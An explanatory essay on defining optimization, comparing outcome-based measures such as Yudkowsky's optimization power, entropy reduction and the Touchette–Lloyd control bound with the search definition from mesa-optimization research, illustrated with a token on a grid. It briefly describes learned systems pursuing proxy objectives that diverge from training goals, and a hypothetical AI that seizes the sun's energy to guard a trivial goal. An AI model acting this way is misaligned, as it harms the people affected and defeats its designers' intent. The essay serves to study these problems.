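# Measuring Optimization by Outcomes or by Internal Search

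## Two ways of saying that a system optimizes

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means finding the option that scores best on some objective, such as the shortest route between two towns or the network weights that give the lowest error. People also use the word for systems such as a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees, a tree that grows back after losing a branch, or a chess program that wins its games. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have been trying to define this second use precisely since at least 2008, but they have not settled on a definition. The research group Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, lists this among its core open problems. Much of the disagreement is about whether to define optimization by what a system brings about or by how it works inside.

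If optimization is a fact about results, a system optimizes when its presence narrows many possible outcomes to a few, however it does so. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures this by how improbable an equally good outcome would have been without optimization. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks for systems that keep reaching the same small set of end states even when disturbed along the way. From here on, an *outcome measure* is any measure of optimization that one can compute from what a system brings about, without looking inside it.

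The other answer, the *search definition*, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through options and picks those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. The paper's standard example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed the cap searched among possible caps.

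The definition a safety team uses determines what it has to check. With an outcome measure, the team runs the system in many situations and records what happens. This works on any system, however opaque, but it requires running the system and covers only the situations the testers thought of. With the search definition, the team inspects the system's mechanism. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, describes a case where inspection is attractive. Someone trains a neural network to earn reward, but without their knowledge the network optimizes some other quantity that has so far correlated with the reward. Filan would be wary of deploying that network and wants a definition that people could check against the code beforehand, since one purpose of a definition is to avoid running such systems at all. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that could be checked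 this way.

The choice of definition also determines which systems count as risky. Hubinger and colleagues worry that systems that search may arise where the programmers never intended optimization, and that these systems may pursue an objective other than the one used in training. If the danger comes from search, a system that steers the world using only stored responses is less concerning. But if the danger comes from competent steering, however it is produced, even a perfect detector of internal search would miss some dangerous systems.

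### A token on a grid

The following invented example recurs throughout. A token sits on a 4-by-4 board, and one square is red and holds a flag. Without a controller, the token ends on each square with probability 1/16. A controller can observe the board and, each turn, move the token one square up, down or sideways, or leave it where it is.

Three different controllers bring the token to the flag from every starting square. The first is a look-up table with 16 entries, one move for each square. It finds the entry for the token's position, makes that move, and does no other computation. The second is a rule that always steps toward red. If the red square is higher or lower than the token, the token moves vertically toward it. If the red square is level with the token, the token moves sideways toward it. If the token is already on red, it stays there. The third is a planner, which stores a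 map of the board with the flag marked on it and the goal of having the token on the flag. Before each move, it generates possible routes on the map, scores them by whether they reach the goal and in how few steps, and makes the first move of the best one.

If the table's entries and the planner's tie-breaking rule also put vertical moves before sideways ones, the three controllers make exactly the same moves from any given start. An observer would then have to read the programs, not just watch the board, to tell which controller is attached.

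A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed into actions, whatever produces that rule. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) uses the term for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent, and gives a good reason not to infer too much from success. A policy of staying against the left wall gets through every maze that has no loops, yet it has little internal structure. The three controllers on the board follow the same policy through three different mechanisms.

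They do so in *training*, at least. Training is the phase in which a learning algorithm adjusts a system until it performs well on a supply of example situations. *Deployment* is the system's use afterwards, in situations that may differ. Hubinger and colleagues show why the difference matters with a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same score there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, their scores can differ, though an agent might also just fail. For the board, suppose training consists of the 16 possible starts, with flag and paint always in the same place. Reaching the flag then always means reaching red and reaching that particular square, so no record of training can distinguish the three.

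### Bits, entropy and the default

Most outcome measures are expressed in bits. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and the token ending on the flag by chance carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

*Entropy* extends this from one event to a distribution over possible outcomes. It is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed that this formula is the only one, up to a choice of unit, that meets three requirements. It must vary continuously with the probabilities. It must grow with the number of equally likely options. And if a choice is split into successive choices, the entropy of the whole must equal the sum of the entropies of the parts, each weighted by how often it arises. On the board,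 for example, naming the token's row takes 2 bits and naming its column takes 2 more, which add up to the 4 bits needed to name its square. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, as it is with any of the three controllers attached.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler, and also known as relative entropy) compares two spreads of probability. If *p* is the distribution of outcomes with the controller and *q* the distribution without it, the divergence of *p* from *q* is Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). The textbook notes *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* describe it as the inefficiency of assuming *q* when the truth is *p*. For the board the numbers are these:

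| Where the token ends | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the default (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each square with probability 1/16 | 4 | 0 |
| The flag or one neighbouring square, 1/2 each | 1 | 3 |
| Always on the flag | 0 | 4 |
| Always on the square farthest from the flag | 0 | 4 |

The order of the two distributions matters in KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them in the third row makes the divergence infinite, because someone certain of the flag's location assigns zero probability to the 15 other squares.

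The two columns add up to 4 in every row only because the default here is uniform. If the board were tilted so that the token ended on the flag half the time without a controller, with the other half spread evenly over the remaining squares, the entropy of the default would be about 2.95 bits. A controller that always reaches the flag would remove all of that entropy, but the KL divergence would be only 1 bit, because the probability of reaching the flag would rise only from 1/2 to 1.

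Measuring optimization by outcomes therefore depends heavily on the *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system under study were absent or did nothing. On the board, this distribution is stipulated. Elsewhere, someone has to supply it, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, assumes that one is available. A commenter on that post objected that finding the right default is almost the entire problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimization has to account for that difference.

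Comparing a system with its own absence can also exclude genuine optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, using a device from the philosophy of free will. We could build such a case on the board by adding a standby controller that takes over whenever the planner is missing. The planner still searches and still brings the token to the flag, but the token would get there without it. The default therefore already puts probability 1 on the flag, and the planner scores 0 bits. This is the opposite of the error with Filan's bottle cap, which passes a test that it ought to fail.

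### Orderings and utilities

The last two rows of the table have identical numbers, although one controller always succeeds and the other always ends as far from the flag as it can. Entropy and KL divergence measure how concentrated or unusual the outcomes are, so judging whether the outcomes are good requires a separate standard.

The weaker way to supply this is a *preference ordering*, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without giving the size of the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preference as a comparison between options, and the ordering as the result of comparing every pair. On the board, one might rank squares higher the fewer steps they are from the flag.

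A ranking of outcomes is not always enough to choose between options that involve chance. A controller might have to choose between a certain finish next to the flag and an even gamble between the flag and the farthest square. The ranking places the certain finish between the gamble's two outcomes, but it doesn't determine which option is better. A *utility function* does, because it assigns each outcome a number and the options can be compared by their averages. If the flag is worth 10, the neighbouring square 8 and the farthest square 0, the certain finish is worth 8 and the gamble averages 5. If the neighbouring square is worth 2 instead, the gamble is better, though the ranking of the squares has not changed.

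Like Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, the utilities have no natural scale or zero point. Multiplying the first set by 3 and adding 7 gives utilities of 37, 31 and 7. The sure thing is now worth 31 and the gamble 22, and every choice stays the same. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts it, only ratios of differences in utility are real. On either scale, the drop from flag to neighbour is a quarter of the drop from neighbour to farthest square. A measure of optimization that changes when someone rescales the utilities therefore partly measures an arbitrary choice of units. Several of the measures that try to use utilities have this problem.

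### Predicting a system by giving it goals

The usual account of where a preference ordering for a chess program or a neural network would come from goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the electrical energy through the circuits (the physical stance), which would work in principle but take far too long. They could follow the program's instructions (the design stance), but the best chess programs had already become too complex for this, even for their own designers. The player can instead work out which move would be most rational, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expect that move. This is the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as having goals and beliefs because doing so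 predicts its behavior. Dennett called the decision to adopt it pragmatic and left open whether the machine really has beliefs.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the objection that the method works on everything, even a lectern. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, one can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that the prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Yudkowsky makes the same point more quantitatively. A description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is is justified only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Saying that a coin "wants to land heads" is no improvement on saying that it "always lands heads".

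The intentional stance is useful on the board, because "It is trying to get the token to the flag" replaces a list of 16 moves. This description works equally well for the table, the rule and the planner. Dennett would accept that result, since *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that one can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

Dennett's *True Believers* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that behaviour contains a real pattern, which the intentional stance picks out. The second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces it. Dennett regarded the first claim as beyond serious doubt for people, and the second as a plausible hypothesis that one can doubt without doubting the first. Outcome measures require only a pattern in behaviour, while the search definition requires that a particular kind of internal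 pattern produce the behaviour.

Filan objects that the intentional stance fails for anyone who has the source code. If an optimizer is a thing whose behaviour one can predict only by assuming a goal, then a planner is not an optimizer to a reader who can compute its every move mechanically, which seems wrong. Dennett partly answers this. He imagines Martians who can predict all of human life from physics, and argues that they would still miss the objective fact that a stockbroker could have placed the same order in indefinitely many physically different ways with the same effect on the market. Whether the stance would successfully predict a system's behaviour is a fact, even for an observer who doesn't need it. But establishing that fact requires knowing how the system behaves across enough situations to tell a goal from a coincidence, and Filan wanted to determine whether a system is an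 optimizer before anyone ran it.

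## Counting how rare an equally good outcome would be

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering and a default distribution, and it asks how likely the default was to do at least as well as the system did. If *x* is the outcome achieved and P is the default distribution, then the *optimization power* in bits is

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(outcomes ranked at least as high as *x*)

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) introduced the idea by counting arrangements of matter. A Toyota Corolla has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and a driver would rank almost every other arrangement of them below the car. The designers hit a tiny target, even though better cars are possible. Taking the logarithm turns such tiny fractions into manageable numbers, so hitting a one-in-a-million target is worth about 20 bits.

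*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller case, in which a system achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. A comment under the post describes a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048, so when the robot tidies it, the score is log₂ 2048 = 11 bits.

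No other square on the 4-by-4 board ranks as high as the flag, so the table, the rule and the planner each score log₂ 16 = 4 bits for reaching it. A controller that always ends on the farthest square scores 0, because every square is at least as good as that one. Entropy and KL divergence gave the same values for ending on the flag and ending on the farthest square, but the preference ordering distinguishes them.

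When an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely the action makes each one. Suppose the flag is in a corner and squares fewer steps from it rank higher. The flag's square and its two neighbours are the three squares at least as good as a neighbour, so reaching a neighbour scores log₂(16/3), or about 2.4 bits. A controller that reaches the flag half the time and a neighbour otherwise averages 3.2 bits.

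This averaging treats differences in rarity as if they were differences in value, but the ranking contains only the order of the outcomes. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares an agent that gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability to one that gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent did better, but with eight equally likely outcomes, Yudkowsky's formula gives the first agent 2.2 bits and the second 1.99. Yet if the third-best outcome were a disaster and the second-best were nearly as good as the best, most people would choose the second agent.

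Luck can also raise the score. With eight equally likely outcomes, a system that changes nothing averages about 1.1 bits, because no outcome scores below zero to offset the lucky ones. Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes a correction for systems that drift up or down the ordering anyway. It averages the change over many starting states and scores a particular run by how much its change differs from that average.

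### Surprise and the cost of naming a goal

In Bayesian terms, the score also measures how much a result this good should surprise someone who believed that nothing was optimizing. *Measuring Optimization Power* concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer.

A commenter there objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with *p*-values. The score uses the probability of getting any result at least as good as the actual one. Bayesian updating compares how probable the actual result would be if an optimizer were present and if none were. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, though it matters less when optimizers of every strength are about equally likely, as the commenter acknowledged.

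Yudkowsky also describes the score as a kind of entropy relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a switch will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the good position removes 1 bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, that entropy has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world ranks higher in the preference ordering even though its total entropy has not fallen. Strictly speaking, the score is the information carried by one event, "an outcome at least this good", rather than an entropy. The two are equal for the switch because it has two equally likely positions.

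This measure requires an ordering of outcomes. Commenting on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the problem of Dennett's lectern, which is that some set of preferences will fit any behaviour. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to require that attributing a goal shorten the total description. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string, but stating the goal takes 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits needed to report the flips, so the total description is no shorter.

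The board is different because the goal can be reused. Naming the flag's square takes 4 bits, and saying that something steers the token there takes a few more. Each run's final square then needs no further description, which saves 4 bits a run. With one run, the full description is still longer than it would be without the goal, but with a hundred runs it is nearly 400 bits shorter. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson relies on this kind of repetition. Most things that people usefully call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them, and things of one kind often have similar preferences.

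Describing a system by a goal adds nothing if a plain description is just as short, as with the coin that always lands heads. A goal is most useful when someone can predict the result but not the steps. For example, a person playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could confidently predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. Some systems follow no ordering of outcomes. If one gene variant outcompetes a second, the second outcompetes a third and the third outcompetes the first, a population can cycle through them forever without moving up any ranking.

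### Dividing up the outcomes and choosing a default

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what exactly "a million random tries" means, and the score depends on the answer. In the original version, one could count the possible outcomes, which on the board gives 1 in 16, or 4 bits. With the same token and controller, recording only "flag" or "not flag" gives 1 in 2, or 1 bit, and dividing each of the other 15 squares into quarters gives 1 in 61, or 5.9 bits.

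A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of this, in which the possible outcomes include countless ways for the laws of physics to break, all ranked below the world in which the laws hold. Anything would then count as achieving an excellent result just by letting physics continue.

Using default probabilities instead of counts fixes this. The token still has a 1/16 chance of landing on the flag however finely one divides the other squares, and worlds with broken physics get almost no probability. Default probabilities also give the robot 11 bits, whereas counting two states, tidy and untidy, would give it 1. But the score now depends entirely on the default. If the owner had put the chance of a tidy room at one in a million, the robot would have scored 20 bits for the same work. If the owner had put it at zero, the score would have been infinite.

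Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, tried to pin down what it means for an optimizer to be absent, and found several candidates:

- The matter that makes up the optimizer is gone.
- The matter is there but does nothing, which requires deciding what counts as doing nothing.
- The optimizer never existed.

These are at least imaginable for an AI in a sealed box, but Altair thought they were much harder to specify for evolution or a forest fire.

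As an alternative, one commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. An AI that affects the world only through a network cable would be compared with random signals on that cable. A paralysed person would be compared with random nerve signals from the same brain, so being unable to raise an arm wouldn't lower their score. Altair replied that random output can be far more destructive than no output. A car with no driver stays still, but one with random controls jerks about and hits things, so even a very bad driver looks skilful by comparison.

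The choice of default also affects scores on the board. If a token is known to start away from the flag and the default is to leave it alone, it never reaches the flag, so any controller that takes it there scores infinitely many bits. If the default is a long series of random moves, with moves off the edge having no effect, the token ends on the flag about 1 time in 16, so the controller scores about 4 bits.

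Even a default that everyone accepts can include an optimizer, as in the standby controller example. In Filan's original case, the optimizer is a good Go player and the standby is a famous master. If the master would win 99% of the time, the player's win counts as about 0.01 bits of optimization. One reply to Filan is that if the player wanted only for their side to win, then they failed to optimize by not handing over to the master. This is fair if the player knows about the master, but in Filan's example they don't.

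All of these defaults also require someone to decide in advance what the optimizer is. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that the same person could build a much better vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard than on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this is why he speaks of optimization *processes*, since building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science. But a measure that requires specifying the optimizer first is of little use for finding where in the world optimization is happening.

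### Rare results, good results and hard problems

Even with the default settled, the scores can look wrong. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then surrounds the sun with machinery to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so the AI scores only about 1 bit.

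The score is correct because the goal was easy, but it leaves out everything else the AI did to achieve that goal, which is what would worry people most. A separate point in *Optimization* suggests a way to measure this. Someone who found alien machinery with superb superconducting cables could infer that something had optimized it, even without knowing what the electricity was for, because the cables solve a subproblem so well. Similarly, ranking outcomes by how much of the sun's energy the AI had captured would give it an enormous score. A safety team that scored the AI only on its final goal would miss how much energy it had captured.

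Armstrong similarly complained that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find by chance but not how good it is. An AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one, but is only slightly better, is not one to fear. Commenters defended this as a feature. Suppose that solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach that level, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. The problem, rather than the AI, then limits how much better the solution can get. Still, the score doesn't show how much is at stake, and a few bits can be worth a great deal if the outcomes differ enormously in value.

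Another reader imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now achieve things that Einstein can't, and so has more optimization power, but no one would call the fool more intelligent. Hanson raised the same worry when he asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered that he had never equated intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as *efficient cross-domain* optimization, which also takes into account the resources used and the range of domains. The bank account is a weak objection to a measure of power, because access to money affects what a system could do to the world.

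The hardest objection to dismiss appears in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which compares two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

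Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the answer at once and don't notice the work of inventing the short program. For a mind making random guesses and told only "right" or "wrong", the first task really would be harder. He therefore treats human *impressiveness* as a more complicated notion that one would have to build on top of optimization power, and that would include how easily people can find a program that solves the whole problem. Deep Blue's programmers, for instance, did their optimization once, while the program had to search afresh in every game.

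Another commenter answered that if the test returned a graded score instead of a yes or no, the string would still be far easier than the song. Armstrong's readers gave a cleaner comparison between two problems. The first is finding the number that must be added to *x* to give *z*, which takes only subtraction. The second is finding the true-or-false settings that make a long logical formula true, which can take standard methods an immense search. If the first problem has 300 binary digits, the second has 300 variables, and each has one correct answer, both score exactly 300 bits. By this measure, a pocket calculator does as well as a program that can solve hard logic problems. Random guessing is a clear baseline, but it doesn't account for any structure that makes a problem easy.

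### Power and effort

The formula also leaves out how much work the system did. One of Armstrong's commenters argued that exhaustive search, which tries every option, would get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score depends on the outcome a system actually achieves. An AI whose exhaustive search needs a million years scores nothing if someone destroys it after one year, because it has achieved nothing. The commenter largely accepted this but noted that exhaustive search will get a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. The score therefore describes a whole system, including its code, hardware and available time, rather than an algorithm on its own.

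Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Without this division, evolution would look at least as intelligent as human engineers, but he thought engineers would far surpass it if given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Hanson objected that simple division made little sense and suggested a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second may be much better designed.

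A trillion random guesses will typically find a roughly one-in-a-trillion outcome, which is 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than random guessing at one guess per operation. Two trillion guesses would add only 1 bit, and getting 80 bits would take about 10²⁴ guesses. Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

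A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished *power*, the effect that others see, whatever produces it, from *effort*, which depends on the particular search and the resources it uses. The table, the rule and the planner have equal power on the board, but the planner spends far more computation on each move, which an observer who sees only the token can't measure. Altair's draft would instead reserve "power" for bits gained per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. A token that starts in the corner opposite the flag gains 4 bits in six moves, or two thirds of a bit per move. This rate measures speed, which an observer can see from outside, but not effort.

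### The world or the observer's knowledge

Probabilities usually depend on what someone knows, so optimization power may not be a fact about a system. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that learning how an agent works would make its results less surprising, and therefore less optimized, so that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* makes the same point with Elon Musk, whose companies' success wouldn't have surprised a sufficiently good predictor, and with an asteroid whose path astronomers can predict years ahead.

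The score depends on how likely the outcome would be *without* the optimizer. Knowing exactly what the robot will do doesn't change how likely the room was to be tidy without it, so part of this worry is mistaken. Learning more about what would happen without the robot can even raise the score, since an owner who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy will give the robot more credit. The defender of the robot example also suggested running a controlled experiment instead of imagining the room without the robot, with two identical messy rooms and the robot in only one of them.

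The asteroid shows that a high score isn't enough by itself. Without the asteroid there would be no crater, so it scores very well on an ordering that ranks the crater first. Yudkowsky's condition for describing something as having a goal excludes the asteroid, because physics already predicts its path and adding a goal doesn't make the prediction any easier. But he acknowledged that this condition depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind, like Dennett's Martians, wouldn't need to describe people as having goals.

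The controlled experiment doesn't make the score wholly objective either. If the two rooms are identical and nothing in them happens by chance, the one without the robot ends up either tidy every time or untidy every time. The default probability is then 1 or 0, and the robot scores either zero bits or infinitely many. A score of 11 bits requires a large collection of rooms in which 1 in 2,048 ends up tidy without the robot, and someone has to choose which rooms to include. Once they have chosen, the score is a fact about the robot and those rooms that anyone could check. Different rooms would give a different score.

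## Entropy reduction over outcomes and the information it needs

Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of the outcomes. Another outcome measure avoids this by comparing how spread out the outcomes are with and without the system:

entropy reduction = H(outcomes by default) − H(outcomes with the system present)

On the board, the table, the rule and the planner each remove all 4 bits.

A single run has no entropy, so a tester has to run the system many times from a stated range of starting points. The measured reduction also depends on how finely the tester records the outcomes. For example, dividing each of the 15 squares without the flag into quarters raises the reduction from 4 bits to about 5.9, whereas Yudkowsky's score stays at 4 if it uses default probabilities.

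### Moving the paint

In training, the flag and the red paint were on the same square. Suppose that square is a corner, and someone repaints the board so that the opposite corner is red, leaving the flag where it was. The red-following rule now takes the token to the new red square from every start, so it still removes 4 bits of entropy. But the designers rank that square as the worst on the board, so the rule scores 0 bits on their ranking.

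The table and the planner don't use the paint, so they still reach the flag and get 4 bits on both measures. If the paint had moved only to a square next to the flag, the rule would still have removed 4 bits of entropy but scored 2.4 bits on the ranking.

This is a small case of dangerous generalization, since the rule is as competent as ever but brings about an outcome its designers didn't want. Entropy reduction detects the competence even if nobody has guessed that the rule follows red. But it can't show that anything has gone wrong, so a safety team would also need the ranking.

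### What a controller has to observe

Removing entropy sometimes requires information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove for each bit that it observes. They gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). They compare a system's state before and after one action, rather than with and without the controller. On the board, the two comparisons agree, because the token starts evenly spread and would stay that way by default. The result is

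ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

where

- *X* is the state before the action, and *C* is the action that the controller chooses.
- ΔH_closed is the entropy before the action minus the entropy after it, for a controller that can use observations. Engineers call this closed-loop control.
- ΔH_open^max is the most entropy that any controller can remove without observing the state, from whichever starting distribution suits it best. This is open-loop, or blind, control.
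- I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between state and action, H(X) − H(X|C). It is the number of bits by which learning the action would reduce someone's uncertainty about the starting state.

Touchette and Lloyd's own example has one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the bit's entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random, so ΔH_open^max is 0. A controller that sees the bit can choose to flip it only when it is 1, so that it always ends at 0. This uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies only about half a bit of information, and the controller removes only about half a bit of entropy. A sensor that is always wrong works as well as a perfect one, because the bit then always ends at 1 and, as with the moved paint, the entropy is the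 same whichever value it ends at.

The proof groups the runs by the action the controller took. Within a group, the action is always the same, so the controller does no better than a blind controller with the same starting states. Entropy within the groups therefore falls by at most ΔH_open^max on average. Grouping the runs has already removed I(X;C) bits of uncertainty about the starting state. Recombining the groups can't lower the entropy, so the total reduction is at most ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

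How much a controller has to observe therefore depends on its surroundings. Suppose the flag is in the top left corner and a move off the edge of the board has no effect. Three moves up and three moves left will bring the token to the flag from any square. If we count the whole sequence as one action, a blind controller removes all 4 bits, and the bound requires no information. Now suppose a token that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Any fixed sequence of moves shifts every starting square by the same amount, so blind control removes no entropy. A controller that always reaches the flag on this board must have 4 bits of information about where the token started. A look-up table can meet this requirement as well as a planner can, so the bound is evidence that a system responds to its surroundings, but not that it searches.

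An observer who sees only outcomes can also use the bound in reverse, to infer the minimum information a controller must have. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer holds a random string of five binary digits. If the controller types the same string, the computer changes its string to 00000. Otherwise it leaves the string alone. One controller sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1. It removes 2.17 bits of entropy, and the best blind controller can remove 1 bit, so an observer can infer that it has at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually has 4. The inferred minimum also depends on which situations the observer tests. If the observer tests only strings that end in 1, the controller succeeds every time and the minimum rises to 3 bits.

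In a chaotic system, a controller needs information just to keep the entropy from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of the logistic map, a simple formula that generates chaotic sequences, with a controller that nudged each one toward a target value. At one setting, uncertainty about the state grows by about 0.59 bits per step without control, so the controller has to gather at least that much information per step to hold the uncertainty constant. The controller came close to the theoretical limit when its sensor rounded the readings, but fell clearly short when the sensor added random noise. Once the controller has stabilized the system, the entropy is the same before and after each step, so comparing the two shows no optimization. The controller's effect shows up only in a comparison with the default, in which the trajectories spread across most of their range.

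The bound is related to W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a 1956 principle from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the different disturbances it faces. On the board with joined edges, a controller with only four sequences of moves to choose from can remove at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality implies the same limit, because a choice among four actions can't carry more than 2 bits of information about the state. The inequality also requires the responses to match the state. A controller that picks among 16 sequences at random has plenty of variety but removes no entropy.

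Ashby and Roger Conant later studied regulators that keep the entropy of an output as low as possible. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends their result to regulators with imperfect information about their environment. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions.

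### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. He conjectured that the answer was one, but in an answer he posted to the question, he wrote that there is no limit.

In the counterexample, a controller types a password and a million-bit message. A display shows the message if the password is right and zeros if it is wrong. With a random 50-bit password, a controller that has to guess can transmit about a billionth of a bit on average. A controller that has seen the password can transmit a million bits, so observing 50 bits adds far more than 50 bits to what it can transmit. With a one-bit password, guessing works half the time and transmits about 500,000 bits on average, so seeing the password adds another 500,000. A longer message would increase this gain.

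Wentworth's result and Touchette and Lloyd's are both correct, and they don't conflict because they measure different quantities. In Wentworth's setup, the system receives a random goal, and the bits of optimization are the most information that the outcome could carry about that goal. This measures how many different outcomes the system could bring about on demand. Entropy reduction measures how reliably it brings about whichever outcome it does. Suppose the goal is to display one particular message. A controller that guesses a one-bit password gets either that message or zeros, with equal probability, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Seeing the password removes only that bit.

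Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 paper called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", in which each observed bit lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than blind control could. Even for entropy, this one-for-one rate is easy to misread, because the blind controller in the comparison can start from any distribution, not just the one the observing controller faces.

*Proof Explained* shows why this matters with a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. Suppose the string is equally likely to be either of two strings, neither of them 00000. A controller that sees which one it is always gets 00000, so it removes 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller guesses right half the time and gets a random string otherwise, which leaves about 3.5 bits. From the same start, observing one bit therefore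 lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits, and this difference grows without limit as the strings get longer. The inequality still holds because a blind controller that started with a known string could keep the entropy at 0.

In both the lock and this game, mistakes have severe consequences, so a little information prevents a large loss. A system can therefore have enormous effects after observing very little. To infer from a system's effects how much it has observed, one has to know what a blind controller could do in the same environment.

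### Ice, rubble and shuffled cards

When a glass of water freezes, its molecules settle into a regular lattice, and each one loses nearly 4 bits of entropy. For the whole glass this comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ bits, against 4 for the token on the board. The cold air around the glass has removed all this entropy from the water without any goal. (The heat that the water gives off raises the entropy of the air by more.)

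One response is to count only the entropy that a system removes beyond what blind control could remove. Freezing would then score 0, since the air does the same thing whatever the water molecules are doing. Filan's bottle cap would also score 0, because it keeps the water in without sensing anything. But so would the six fixed moves that sweep the token into the corner, even if an engineer had carefully worked them out to reach the flag.

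The change in entropy depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a building, if left standing, is equally likely to end up in any of eight uses, such as a school or a hotel. Demolishing it with explosive charges leaves one outcome, rubble, instead of eight, which removes 3 bits of entropy. But if we record the position of every brick, the charges increase the entropy, because the bricks can land in far more ways than they can form a standing building. The charges have no goal under either description, although the people who placed them do.

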